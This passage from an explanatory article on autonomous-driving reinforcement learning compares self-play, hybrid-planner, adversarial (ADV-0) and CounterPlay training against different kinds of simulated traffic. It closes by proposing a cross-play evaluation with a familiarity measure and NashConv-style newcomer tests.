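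Replayed cars never brake or move aside for the policy being tested, so they are hardest for policies that rely on others' cooperation, as self-play policies often do. Their recorded movements also fit what the ego vehicle's human driver did, which gives an advantage to a policy that drives like that person. This may explain why SMART gets its highest score in replayed traffic.

More training did not steadily reduce the self-play policy's collisions among IDM cars. Distelzweig and colleagues tested saved versions of the policy at intervals up to 100 billion steps. Its collision rate among copies of itself stayed close to zero throughout, while its rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times higher. The gap was even wider with a more elaborate reward that had a crash penalty six times as large. Too little training or too small a penalty is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

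The missing control is the same network trained among IDM cars and tested in both kinds of traffic. That policy should crash more among IDM cars than among self-play cars if IDM traffic is harder, but do better among IDM cars if the problem is overfitting to the training traffic. Without that comparison, the collisions make overfitting likely but don't show how much of the lost score is due to it.

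### Keeping self-play in reserve

The benchmark's developers also propose a fix that needs no further training. Their hybrid planner uses PDM whenever at least one of PDM's 15 plans is acceptable. If every plan would have the car crash, leave the road or make no progress, the planner instead simulates the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second each, assuming that other cars keep their current speed and direction, and carries out the best.

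The hybrid worked well on the interactive set, scoring 74.0 among self-play cars, 57.1 among IDM cars and 52.4 among replayed cars. Its crash rate among IDM cars was 0.8 percent, a fifth of the self-play policy's rate.

Its score still fell 23 percent from self-play traffic to IDM traffic, almost the same percentage as the self-play policy's, and it caused crashes in 11.5 percent of replayed scenarios. In cautious traffic it scored 39.1, slightly below the self-play policy's 40.1. Part of its overall gain may also come from ranking the eight actions with the benchmark's own scoring formula.

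### Training against an adversary

Another approach is to look for drivers who make the policy fail and then train against them. Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) did this on a simulated highway in *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They froze a trained ego driver and taught an adversary to make it crash, with the largest reward when only the ego vehicle crashed. They then trained a new ego driver among such adversaries, and it earned more reward and lasted longer than the original.

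A single frozen adversary exposes only the weaknesses of the driver it trained against. ADV-0, the system in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), keeps updating both sides. Its aim is

max over π of min over ψ of J(π, ψ),

where π is the ego vehicle's policy and ψ the adversary's. Training alternates between the two:

1. A network trained on ordinary traffic proposes several paths for another vehicle.
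2. The program estimates how much reward the ego vehicle would earn against each path, by comparing the path with the ego vehicle's recent driving.
3. It selects a path at random, favouring those that leave the ego vehicle with less reward.
4. It adjusts the network to propose more paths like the harmful ones, with a penalty for moving too far from ordinary traffic.
5. The ego vehicle trains against the selected paths, and the cycle repeats.

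In theory, the best adversary multiplies a path's ordinary probability by e^(−J/T), where J is the ego vehicle's reward and T is a temperature. Suppose the ego vehicle always goes in the merge game, and other drivers ordinarily go 10 percent of the time. At T = 5, the adversary would go about half the time, and at T = 1 almost always. If the ego vehicle always yields, the adversary can harm it by yielding too, which causes a deadlock. ADV-0 can find such failures because it targets the whole reward, not just collisions.

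The policies were tested against adversaries from other methods, a form of cross-play. The table gives crash rates averaged over six reinforcement learning algorithms. CAT and SAGE are earlier methods for generating dangerous traffic, and none of the policies in the table trained against SAGE.

| Training traffic | Tested in replayed traffic | Tested against CAT | Tested against ADV-0 | Tested against SAGE |
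|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 20.9% | 36.8% | 37.4% | 33.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 31.3% | 33.2% | 30.7% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 27.1% | 28.9% | 26.3% |

ADV-0's policies crashed less than CAT's, even against CAT's own adversary. They also completed more of their routes, so they weren't avoiding crashes just by driving timidly. In dangerous scenes taken from real recordings, with traffic that reacted, ADV-0's policies had near misses 63 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for policies trained on replayed recordings.

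Most of the benefit comes from ADV-0's selection of harmful paths rather than from the adversary's learning. Across five test settings, the average crash rate was 32.0 percent after training on recordings, 25.8 percent with path selection alone, and 24.0 percent when the adversary also learned. A policy that still crashes in 16 percent of replayed scenes is also far from ready for the road.

The larger difficulty is the assumption that other drivers want the ego vehicle to fail. In the merge game, the best defence against an unrestricted adversary is to go one time in twelve. This guarantees an average of −0.83 whether the other driver goes or yields, but when the other driver yields, going would earn 1. ADV-0 limits this problem by keeping its adversary close to ordinary traffic.

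*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also proves that an idealised version of the game converges, and it gives a lower bound on reward in real traffic. The bound is very loose. It subtracts a term that grows with the KL divergence between the adversary's traffic and ordinary traffic. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, this term exceeds the largest possible value once the divergence passes about 0.00005. The evidence for ADV-0 therefore comes from its test results.

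### Retrying failures in a different style

A self-play policy can fail more often by hesitating than by crashing. The policy that *CounterPlay* starts from ran out of time in 23.1 percent of interactive tests and caused a collision in 3.8 percent. It often kept waiting for a gap, and more self-play mostly repeated the same hesitation.

After a failed attempt, CounterPlay returns to an earlier moment and has the ego vehicle retry the task in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. It normally restarts from the last saved moment at which the critic's estimate of future reward was at least halfway up from its value at the failure to its recent peak.

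A retry counts only if the ego vehicle reaches its goal and doesn't cause any other vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so earlier than it would have. The program repeats the successful retry with new random choices to check that it wasn't luck. It then trains the policy to drive that way under its normal setting. The whole process used one billion steps, 1 percent of the original training.

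CounterPlay raised the average score over the eight kinds of interactive traffic from 58.5 to 66.6, while the same amount of further self-play raised it only to 58.7. CounterPlay also fixed 45.9 percent of the timeouts, compared with 4.9 percent for further self-play. Its advantage was largest among replayed, IDM and SMART cars, at 8.7 to 10.0 points, although the policy had trained only among copies of itself.

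Some of the gain comes from bolder driving, as the results for two settings of the ego vehicle show.

| Policy | Score, normal setting | Crashes caused, normal | Score, aggressive setting | Crashes caused, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original self-play policy | 58.5 | 3.75% | 69.9 | 4.38% |
| With further self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% | 69.5 | 3.12% |
| With CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57% | 73.6 | 1.92% |

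Simply switching the original policy to the aggressive setting gave it a higher score than CounterPlay had in the normal setting, but also more crashes. With both in the aggressive setting, CounterPlay scored 3.7 points higher and caused fewer than half as many crashes, so it taught the policy something about when to drive aggressively.

Two other changes to the same policy helped less. Letting older versions of the policy drive some of the cars left the interactive score at 58.7, which suggests that not just any mixture of past policies is enough. Those versions may have been too similar to add much variety. Penalizing departures from human driving also left the interactive score at 58.7, but raised the random-set score to 69.9, compared with 68.2 for further self-play.

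CounterPlay leaves more than half of the interactive timeouts unresolved. It can find a repair only if one of its five styles produces it. It checks for harm to other vehicles during training, but the final tests did not measure that harm. Four of the eight kinds of test traffic also come from the network it started with, so a test with a different starting policy and simulator would be valuable.

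### The missing comparison

No study appears to have compared fixed-level, mixed-level and self-play training under equal conditions, using drivers the policies had not trained with. The level-1 driver in *Act to Reason* transferred badly to mixed traffic, but all the drivers in that test came from the same level-k hierarchy. BehaviorBench has much more varied traffic but no level-k policy.

A fair comparison would require training a level-2 driver, a mixed-level driver and a self-play driver in one simulator, with the same network, reward and number of decisions. It should also include a driver trained among IDM cars and a self-play driver trained with varied reward weights. Each method needs several runs, because the best and worst runs of a single method may differ more than the methods do.

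Every policy should then drive in every other policy's training traffic. This would separate familiarity from difficulty. Let S(A, B) be the score of a policy that trained in traffic A when it drives in traffic B. The effect of familiarity is

F = [S(A, A) − S(A, B)] − [S(B, A) − S(B, B)].

Suppose a self-play policy scores 60 in self-play traffic and 45 in IDM traffic. If an IDM-trained policy scores 50 in self-play traffic and 35 in IDM traffic, both scores fall by 15, so F is zero and IDM traffic is harder for both policies. If the IDM-trained policy instead scores 40 in self-play traffic and 50 in IDM traffic, F is 25, and each policy does better in the traffic it trained with.

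The main test would use drivers that no policy had trained with, including imitation models such as SMART and people in a driving simulator. Researchers should report crashes, timeouts and completed merges separately, because a single score can hide the fact that a policy avoids crashes only by never merging.

The last step is to freeze each finished policy and train a newcomer to share the road with it, using the ordinary driving reward. The newcomer's gain over the driver it replaces is one term of NashConv. The ego vehicle's results matter too, because a newcomer that learns to go ahead of a hesitant ego vehicle may help both. A second newcomer, rewarded when the ego vehicle fails, would test for dangerous weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can miss the best response, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the largest possible gain. Each newcomer should therefore train several times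 from different starting points, and the report should use the largest gain.
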